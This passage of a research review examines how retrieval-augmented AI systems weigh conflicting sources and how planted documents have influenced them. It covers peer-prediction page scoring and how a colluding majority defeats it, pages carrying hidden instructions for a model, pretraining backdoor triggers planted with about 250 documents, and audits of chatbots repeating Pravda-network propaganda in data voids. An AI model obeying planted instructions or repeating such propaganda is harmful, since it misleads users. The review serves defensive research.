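| Politician A | 388 | 0.165 | 0.175 | 0.949 | 0.835 |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.606 | 0.539 | 0.932 | 0.606 |
| X account | 244 | 0.738 | 0.660 | 0.795 | 0.738 |

The estimates are close, but the politicians were an easy case. Their claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so the news results may have included published fact-checks. The X posts were recent and had less coverage, and verdicts on them were only about six percentage points better than calling every post true. The scores also cover only claims that fact-checkers chose to examine, which may be less accurate than a politician's other statements.

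A later design, *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), uses reliability earlier in the process. It multiplies a page's retrieval score by a term for its source's reliability, so an unreliable page is less likely to reach the model. For example, a page with a retrieval score of 0.9 and a source reliability of 0.4 would end up with 0.36. It would rank below a page with a retrieval score of 0.7 and a source reliability of 0.8, which would end up with 0.56.

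### Rewarding informative agreement

In *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025), researchers at Google and Harvard apply peer prediction, which rewards informative agreement, to search engines that summarise several web pages. They assume that web authors want their pages to influence the summary, and try to make honest, careful writing the best way to achieve that.

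The system randomly splits the retrieved pages into two groups. A language model summarises one group and breaks the summary into single claims. The model then checks whether each page in the other group supports, contradicts or takes no position on each claim. The groups then swap roles. Authors can't choose the claims their own pages are checked against, because those claims come from other documents. The system scores each page, drops those below a threshold, and writes the final summary from the rest.

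A page's score against another page is:

score = (share of claims on which the two take the same position) − (share of matches when each page's position is on a different claim)

If either page takes no position, the pair doesn't count as a match. The subtraction removes agreement unrelated to the content of the claims. Suppose there are many claims, half of them true, and the other page always judges them correctly.

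| The page being scored | Agreement on the same claim | Agreement across different claims | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| judges every claim correctly | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| judges 75% correctly, whether true or false | 75% | 50% | 0.25 |
| judges half the claims correctly, silent on the rest | 50% | 25% | 0.25 |
| endorses everything | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| contradicts everything | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| judges every claim wrongly | 0% | 50% | −0.50 |

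A page that endorses everything agrees with its peer on half of the claims, but it would agree just as often if someone shuffled them. In general, the expected score is:

2π(1 − π) × (coverage of page 1) × (coverage of page 2) × (informativeness of page 1) × (informativeness of page 2)

Here π is the share of claims that are true, and coverage is the share of claims on which a page takes a position. Informativeness is the probability that a page supports a true claim minus the probability that it supports a false one. A page's final score is its average over all the other pages.

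The formula has two weaknesses. An accurate page on a narrow subject scores low because it doesn't address most of the claims. Scores also fall when nearly all the claims are true. If 95% of them are true, even two perfect pages score only 0.095 against each other, so a fixed threshold could exclude good pages on an uncontroversial subject. Jiang and colleagues suggest adapting the threshold to the kind of question.

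### What the guarantee assumes

Jiang and colleagues prove that, as the number of claims grows, honest reporting does at least as well as any other strategy and better than any uninformative one. The proof makes three main assumptions: the claims are independent of one another, the pages err independently given the truth of a claim, and the other pages are informative on average, so agreeing with them is usually a sign of being right.

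The method may need many claims. Accurate pages scored about 0.1 in the experiments, and at that score the paper's bound requires roughly 5,400 claims to guarantee that no substantial distortion gains an author more than a tenth of the value of being included. A summary of a few web pages would contain far fewer. But the bound is conservative, and the method may separate good pages from bad ones with far fewer claims than it requires.

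A colluding majority breaks both the second and the third assumptions. Suppose five of seven pages tell the same false story and two tell the truth. Half of the claims come from each story, and every page supports its own side's claims and contradicts the other's. Two pages on the same side score 0.5 against each other, and two on opposite sides score −0.5:

each colluding page: (4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5) ÷ 6 = 0.17

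each honest page: (1 × 0.5 − 5 × 0.5) ÷ 6 = −0.33

The system would keep the five colluding pages and drop the honest ones, and an honest author could get into the summary only by repeating their false claim. Anyone who could run enough websites could create such a majority.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that if ten sources agree and one disagrees, their method gives no basis for preferring the one. They suggest removing near-copies first and giving more weight to agreement with reputable sources. If the honest pages in the example have a weight of 1 and the colluding pages 0.1, the honest pages score 0.17 and the colluding ones −0.33. But the reputations have to come from outside the method.

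### How peer prediction did in experiments

For each question in two existing datasets, the researchers generated four accurate pages, one accurate but very short page, one deceptive page, and one page with hidden instructions for the model to ignore the other sources. The table shows how often the final summary gave the right answer.

| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
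| Prompt to include only majority claims | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Keeping claims that most pages support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Peer prediction | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The ordinary summaries were mostly wrong even though accurate pages always outnumbered false ones, so removing the bad pages before the model writes seems to matter a great deal. On Natural Questions, the four accurate pages averaged 0.10 to 0.11, the page with hidden instructions 0.03 and the deceptive page 0.02. The short accurate page averaged only 0.04, below the threshold of 0.06, so the system would often have dropped it because it was short.

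Another test added four pages designed to contradict every claim. A scoring rule based on agreement with the majority scored these pages at about 0.93 and the honest pages below zero, and only 9.5% of its summaries were right. Peer prediction scored the four pages at almost zero, and 74.2% of its summaries were right. But the researchers had lowered the threshold to 0.01 for this test. The uninformative pages had pulled the honest pages' average score down to 0.03, below the original threshold.

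The last test used real web pages for 43 questions from Liu, Ning and colleagues' dataset of conflicting search results, with hidden instructions added to one inaccurate page. Peer prediction was right 65.9% of the time, compared with 46.3% for an ordinary summary. The page with instructions scored clearly lowest, but the deceptive page averaged 0.047, barely below the weakest accurate page at 0.049. None of these tests had a majority of pages giving the same false answer.

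The method cost about $0.07 per question at commercial prices.

### Scoring pages by their features

*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) judges documents partly by properties that don't depend on agreement. A small classifier compares every pair of retrieved documents for contradictions and passes uncertain cases to a language model. If the conflict is about a fact, a language model rates each document from 0 to 1 on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others.

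The system gives more weight to features on which the documents differ more. If all of them are equally recent, recency gets no weight. It then measures each document's distance from an ideal document, with the best rating on every feature, and from a worst one:

closeness = distance from the worst ÷ (distance from the worst + distance from the ideal)

On 200 factual conflicts, this method's choice of document matched the human judges' 82.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% for weighting the five features equally and 78.3% for asking a language model to choose directly. Authority and recency had the most influence.

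However, these weights depend only on how much each feature varies between documents, and a feature can vary a lot without helping to predict which document is right. If specificity varied most, a page full of precise but invented details could score highest. The authority ratings also come from a language model, so they may reflect its bias toward popular sources.

Across three benchmarks, the full system answered 66% to 71% of questions correctly, 5.3 to 6.1 percentage points more than a single prompt with instructions to find and resolve conflicts. Part of the gain may have come from the AI judge's bias toward well-organised answers. When Wang and colleagues removed the notes about conflicts from their system's answers, the advantage shrank to 3.1 to 3.7 points.

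*Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) reports a similar gain, an average of 3.8 points over the strongest baseline, without scoring sources by reputation. The system prompts the model for several different answers from memory, condenses the retrieved pages, and adds a written report on how the answers and pages conflict. Removing the report lowered a small Llama model's score by 1.5 to 3.6 points on three datasets.

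These results suggest that pointing out a conflict helps even if the system knows nothing about the sources. In the *ConflictScore* experiment, telling the model which of its claims had conflicting evidence raised its TruthfulQA score from 82.60 to 85.03. Adding the trust ratings described in the previous section produced only about one more correct answer. That test was preliminary, and the model judged trustworthiness from the documents alone, so it is weak evidence about scores based on a real track record.

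### Kept scores and fresh scores

A reliability score kept across many questions is based on more evidence than one computed from the few pages that a search returns for a single question. A simulated source in Hwang and colleagues' study answered about 120 of the 200 test questions. If its true reliability was 0.8 and the answer key was correct, the standard error of its score was about 0.04. A score computed from a few pages is much noisier, and an attacker needs to control only those pages to manipulate it.

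Stored scores go out of date. Hwang and colleagues point out that someone could hack a reliable account and use it to spread falsehoods until the scores are next updated. A new website has no score, and on specialised subjects there may be too few other sources to check against. Scores calculated afresh work on unfamiliar pages and can change as soon as a trusted source starts contradicting the others.

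A system could use both, much as the Admiralty code rates the source with a letter and the report with a number. Jiang and colleagues propose running peer prediction on a sample of searches and saving the results as reputations, which would also reduce computation. The system could then use those reputations to weight agreement with each page in later searches. If a source with a good reputation suddenly scored badly, the system could flag the case for checking instead of trusting either the reputation or the new score.

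### When to report the disagreement

Choosing a winner is wrong for some questions. Cattan and colleagues match the response to the reason for the disagreement.

| Reason | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are compatible | "CI" in police work can mean confidential informant or circle inspector | combine them without presenting a debate |
| Opinions or research findings differ | whether fasting helps people with diabetes | describe the positions neutrally |
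| Some pages are out of date | 35, 37 or 38 countries recognise same-sex marriage | give the latest figure |
| A page is wrong | a page gives the date of a season's last episode as its first | ignore that page |

Some disagreements disappear on closer reading. Search extracts gave 1933, 1937 and 1955 as the year Toyota "first came", but in the full articles these dates referred to different events, such as the founding of a division or the release of a car. A system that scored the sources on them would have penalised accurate pages.

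ConflictRAG also varies its response by type of conflict, and its accuracy on one benchmark fell by 7.9 percentage points when it treated every conflict as factual. However, its classifier identified the type correctly only 74.3% of the time on that benchmark and 65.7% on another, and opinions were the hardest type to recognise.

A factual question can also have one right answer that the evidence doesn't settle. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) measures this uncertainty. A small language model estimates how strongly each passage supports each candidate answer, and gives any remaining belief to "undecided". Suppose one passage puts 0.8 on answer X and 0.2 on undecided, and another does the same for answer Y. Multiplying the beliefs gives:

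the passages contradict each other: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64

only X has support: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

only Y has support: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

both are undecided: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

A standard rule for combining such beliefs discards the contradiction and rescales the rest, which leaves an uncertainty of only 0.04/0.36 = 0.11. EvidentialRAG instead adds 60% of the contradiction to the uncertainty, which becomes 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.64 = 0.42. The system answers directly if the uncertainty is below 0.35. From 0.35 to 0.65 it describes the disagreement, as it would here, and from 0.65 upwards it declines to give a definite answer.

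On questions with unreliable or contradictory evidence, 34.8% of the system's responses contained unsupported claims, compared with 45.3% for Corrective RAG, an earlier method that checks the quality of retrieved pages. The system acknowledged real conflicts 51.2% of the time, compared with 35.2% for Corrective RAG, but it also declined to answer more often (39.2% compared with 25.1%). The two were about equally accurate on ordinary questions from the same benchmark.

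The rule is flawed because its result depends on the order in which it combines passages. If two passages support X and a third supports Y, each with 0.8 as before, the uncertainty is 0.47 when the passage for Y comes last and 0.22 when it comes first. The system would report a disagreement in the first case and simply answer X in the second.

Asking a model to be balanced isn't enough to make it report conflicts. When GPT-5.4 Mini wrote reports from conflicting documents in *ConflictScore*, 51.3% of its claims had evidence both for and against them. Detailed instructions to hedge and mention conflicts lowered this only to 50.2%. The measure may be too strict, since it can count "one source reports X, another reports Y" as two one-sided claims.

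A system should weigh the sources before deciding whether a disagreement is worth reporting. EvidentialRAG treats all passages as equally reliable, so in the example above, a single worthless page supporting Y could make a well-supported answer look controversial. If a system does report a disagreement, it should name the sources on each side and give their dates, so that the reader can judge whether the conflict is real.

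## What have planted documents done to AI systems?

Researchers call it poisoning when someone plants documents to change what an AI system says or does. A planted document can reach the system in two ways. If a crawler collects it for a pretraining corpus, the document affects the model's parameters, and the effect can last as long as the model stays in use. A search tool can also retrieve the document when a user asks a question. It can then affect answers within hours of publication, but only those for which the tool retrieves it.

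In experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour during pretraining. Most of the evidence from the real web concerns chatbots that search it. In tests, these chatbots repeated false or contested claims in 5% to about 70% of their answers, depending heavily on how the testers chose their questions.

### Hidden triggers in pretraining

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to find out how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through ordinary text. These documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise.

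Poisoning worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the corpus. If so, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents to match that 0.0035% share in the largest model.

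The number of documents also mattered more than their share when the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The same was true in fine-tuning, where the trigger made models comply with harmful requests. A hundredfold increase in clean fine-tuning data hardly changed the attack's success rate.

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the triggers survive the later training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching trigger. Their largest training set had 260 billion tokens, and the mixture for *Olmo 3* is about 23 times that size, so researchers still need to check whether the number of planted documents required stays constant at the scale of current models.

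More than 99.9% of the text in the main experiments was clean, but this honest majority gave no protection. An attacker can choose a trigger that ordinary text hardly ever covers, so the clean documents don't contradict the poisoned ones. The finished model also violates the assumption that a source behaves the same way over time. Anyone who tested it only on questions without the trigger would find nothing wrong.

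The same assumption fails when an attacker alters a source with a good record. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset. That share of Dolma is almost 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the largest model. A reliability score based on Wikipedia's past accuracy wouldn't reveal false edits made shortly before a crawler copied the page.

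### Planting a false belief

Honest documents usually contradict a planted false claim, whereas nothing else in the corpus contradicts what a planted trigger teaches. Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents that give Australia's capital as Sydney, while 100,000 honest documents give it as Canberra. The false version makes up about 0.25% of the documents that name the capital. If the attacker instead plants 250 documents with a false date for a minor duke's title, and only three honest documents mention the date, the false version makes up 98.8%.

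Krestnikov's small models usually favored the more common version when the false answers followed a consistent rule. If larger models do the same, an attacker should need more documents when there is more honest coverage. The trigger experiments can't confirm this, because none of them planted a false belief.

*Believe It or Not* and work by Mayne and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can implant false facts. But both experiments trained the model on concentrated, one-sided text, so they don't show how many documents an attacker would need among the billions in a pretraining corpus.

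A government that controls a country's media can influence training data on a much larger scale. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. Honest sources can't form a majority in the training data if censorship removes competing accounts.

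*TildeOpen LLM* gives a similar reason for filtering Russian text on politically sensitive subjects. Most Russian-language web content comes from Russia, where the state suppresses views that contradict its own. The developers also cite an audit of chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. But that audit can't show whether the chatbots learned false claims in training, because many of them could search the web.

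### Planted pages in search results

A retrieved page does harm only if the search returns it and the model then repeats it:

chance of harm = P(search returns the page) × P(model repeats it, once returned)

Laboratory tests usually give the planted page directly to the model, so they measure only how likely the page is to mislead a model that has read it. In Jiang and colleagues' test, two bad pages among seven made most ordinary summaries wrong, but most summaries were right when peer prediction filtered the pages first.

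Models also seldom decline to answer when the evidence is poor. Schuster and colleagues repeated their experiment on conflicting tables, adding the option "Can't be answered". Most of the 13 models still usually chose one of the two values, even with no information about the sources. The three OLMo 2 models gave the added option an average probability of 1.3% or less.

Estimating the first probability requires tests of complete chatbots with their own search tools. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC News stories over 14 days in February 2026. Four chatbots were right more than 90% of the time, GPT-5 was right 85.0% of the time, and the older GPT-4o mini was right 69.0% of the time. The best systems' accuracy fell by 11–13% when they had to answer in their own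 words.

The chatbots made more than 70% of their errors because they failed to find the right source. When they found it, they almost always answered correctly. BBC stories are easy to find, so these results apply when coverage is good. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other five languages. On the Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

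The researchers also altered small facts in some questions. Models that had scored 88–96% on accurate questions scored 19–70% on the altered ones, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false fact 64% of the time. The researchers invented these false facts, so no propaganda site had planted them. A chatbot that repeats a falsehood in an audit may therefore have taken it from the question rather than from a planted page.

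### The Pravda network

The best-studied case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that Viginum, a French government agency, exposed in February 2024. *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026), written for the Finnish company CheckFirst, reports that the network had published more than 15 million articles on 88 websites in 47 languages by November 2026. NewsGuard's count in March 2025 was higher, at 150 domains. The European Union sanctioned the company behind the network in July 2025, but the sites kept publishing.

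The network republishes Russian state media, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels and official websites in bulk, and writes nothing of its own. A program that wrongly treated each site as an independent source could therefore count one Telegram post dozens of times. Deduplication would remove word-for-word copies but could leave the translations.

Few people read the sites directly. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reports that one of the network's English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month and another 1,006. NewsGuard and the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, take this as a sign that the network's real target is AI systems. In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference there that spreading Russian narratives could change AI worldwide. His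 remarks show that some propagandists want to influence AI, but they don't show that the network has done so.

Links from better-known sites could make the Pravda network's articles look more trustworthy. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents links to the network in Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes on X. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found that hundreds of other web pages also link to it. A system that treats a link from a trusted site as evidence of reliability would give Pravda some trust.

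### NewsGuard's audits

For its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to ten chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 responses, 151 repeated the claim, 82 gave no real answer and 217 debunked it.

Only 56 answers linked to a Pravda story that spread a false claim, so at least 95 of the 151 false answers had no such link. Some of the answers without links could still have drawn on the Pravda network, since two of the chatbots didn't cite sources. Others may have come from the outlets Pravda copies, the model's training data, or the wording of the prompt.

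The hostile prompts made up a third of the test, and NewsGuard didn't publish separate results for them, so the overall rate is hard to interpret. But less hostile questions also produced false answers. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although he hadn't banned it. Four wrongly confirmed that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump.

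The table adds results from four other NewsGuard reports: *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

| Audit | Claims | Repeated | No answer | Debunked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | in the news | 18% | 31% | 51% |
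| March 2025 | from Pravda | 34% | 18% | 48% |
| May 2025 | from Pravda | 24% with "no answer" | – | 76% |
| July 2025 | in the news | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | in the news | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| January 2026 | in the news | over 28% | – | – |

NewsGuard's headline finding for August 2025 was that chatbots' rate of false information had nearly doubled in a year. The share of claims they debunked also rose, from 51% to 65%, because chatbots with web search had stopped declining to answer. Counting only the questions they answered, the false share rose from 26% to 35%.

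The results also vary a lot from month to month. The combined share of false answers and non-answers was 40% in June 2025, 25% in July and 35% in August. Both the chatbots and the claims change between audits. The January 2026 audit used only ten claims, so one convincing falsehood affected a tenth of the answers.

### Data voids

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*), Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute NewsGuard's account. They suggest that chatbots cite Pravda mainly in data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running each prompt four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited the Pravda network.

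The citations depended on the kind of prompt.

| Prompts | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| 3 on broad claims that major outlets had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| 5 from NewsGuard's audit | 160 | 14 |
| 5 on details found only in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 |

Only four of the 34 answers used the link to support a false claim. About two thirds of the other 30 warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to a disinformation campaign, while the rest presented Pravda as one side among conflicting reports.

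The choice of prompts can explain only part of the gap between 5% and NewsGuard's 34%. Even if all 21 false answers had come from the five NewsGuard prompts, their rate would have been only 13%. The scoring also differed, since NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with a caveat. The two groups tested different sets of chatbots, and companies had several weeks after NewsGuard's report to fix the failures it described.

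The 416 answers came from 13 prompts, with 32 answers to each. Repeated answers from the same chatbot mostly agreed, so the evidence on prompt types rests on 13 questions rather than 416 independent answers. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot.

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had manipulated the models, Pravda links should have appeared for every kind of prompt. That would be a reasonable test of broad influence, but an operation could also succeed by influencing answers only on subjects that few other sources cover. The researchers can't rule this out, though they think it unlikely because the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject.

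NewsGuard's side agrees about the weakness, though not about the network's role. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), by a co-author of the March audit, describes how propaganda exploits gaps in online information. Whatever the network intends, the assumption of adequate coverage fails. If a search returns only Pravda pages, no weighting of those pages can recover the truth.

### The audits of 2026

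Later audits fit this explanation, because failure rates were highest where testers had looked for voids. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) used questions on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. These figures show how the models behave in a void, but don't measure how often ordinary users encounter one.

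NPR and NewsGuard tested better-known falsehoods in July 2026. They asked six chatbots about each of 15 narratives from China, Iran and Russia twice, once neutrally and once as if it were true, with no hostile prompts. The chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. They failed to challenge the claim at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. The remaining answers were mixed.

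On 18 of 120 first pages of search results (15%), the only relevant links repeated the falsehood. The chatbots look slightly better by comparison than they should, because one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary links.

Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Reliability scores can make this kind of error worse, because a system that matched the name without checking the origin would have given the video the magazine's good score.

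The language of the question also matters. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants around Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The rate didn't rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve pages. An honest majority among English search results therefore doesn't guarantee one in Russian. These are citation rates, though, and the Harvard study shows that an assistant can cite a page while rejecting its claim.

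In FDD's event transcript *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), a speaker reported that models cited more Russian propaganda as prompts went from neutral to malicious.

### What reduces the damage

GDI suggests a regularly updated list of sites for AI systems to exclude. Such a list would remove many copies, but NewsGuard points out that the Pravda network keeps adding domains and that the original outlets would remain. Blocking only the original outlets doesn't work either, because the network helps sanctioned sources get around restrictions, as DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) explains. A useful list has to cover both the network and the original outlets, and be updated as the sites change.

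Another approach is to publish accurate reporting where little exists. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, which other reliable sources may also cover, so the fact-checks may not explain the whole difference. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation both before and after it published a correction.

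Corrections also take time. DFRLab describes a fabricated story about Armenian tomatoes that spread to eighteen languages in 29 hours. During those hours, even a subject that journalists later cover well can be a data void.

Companies can fix individual failures quickly. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. That protects users who ask the same questions, but it doesn't show that the system handles new falsehoods any better. Such fixes can also make an audit score out of date within weeks.

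A more general defence would trace claims to their origin. CheckFirst records which sources the Pravda network copies, so a retrieval system could use those records to treat the same story on dozens of Pravda sites as one claim from one Telegram channel. If it found no independent report, it could show the user that the claim has a single origin, or return no answer.
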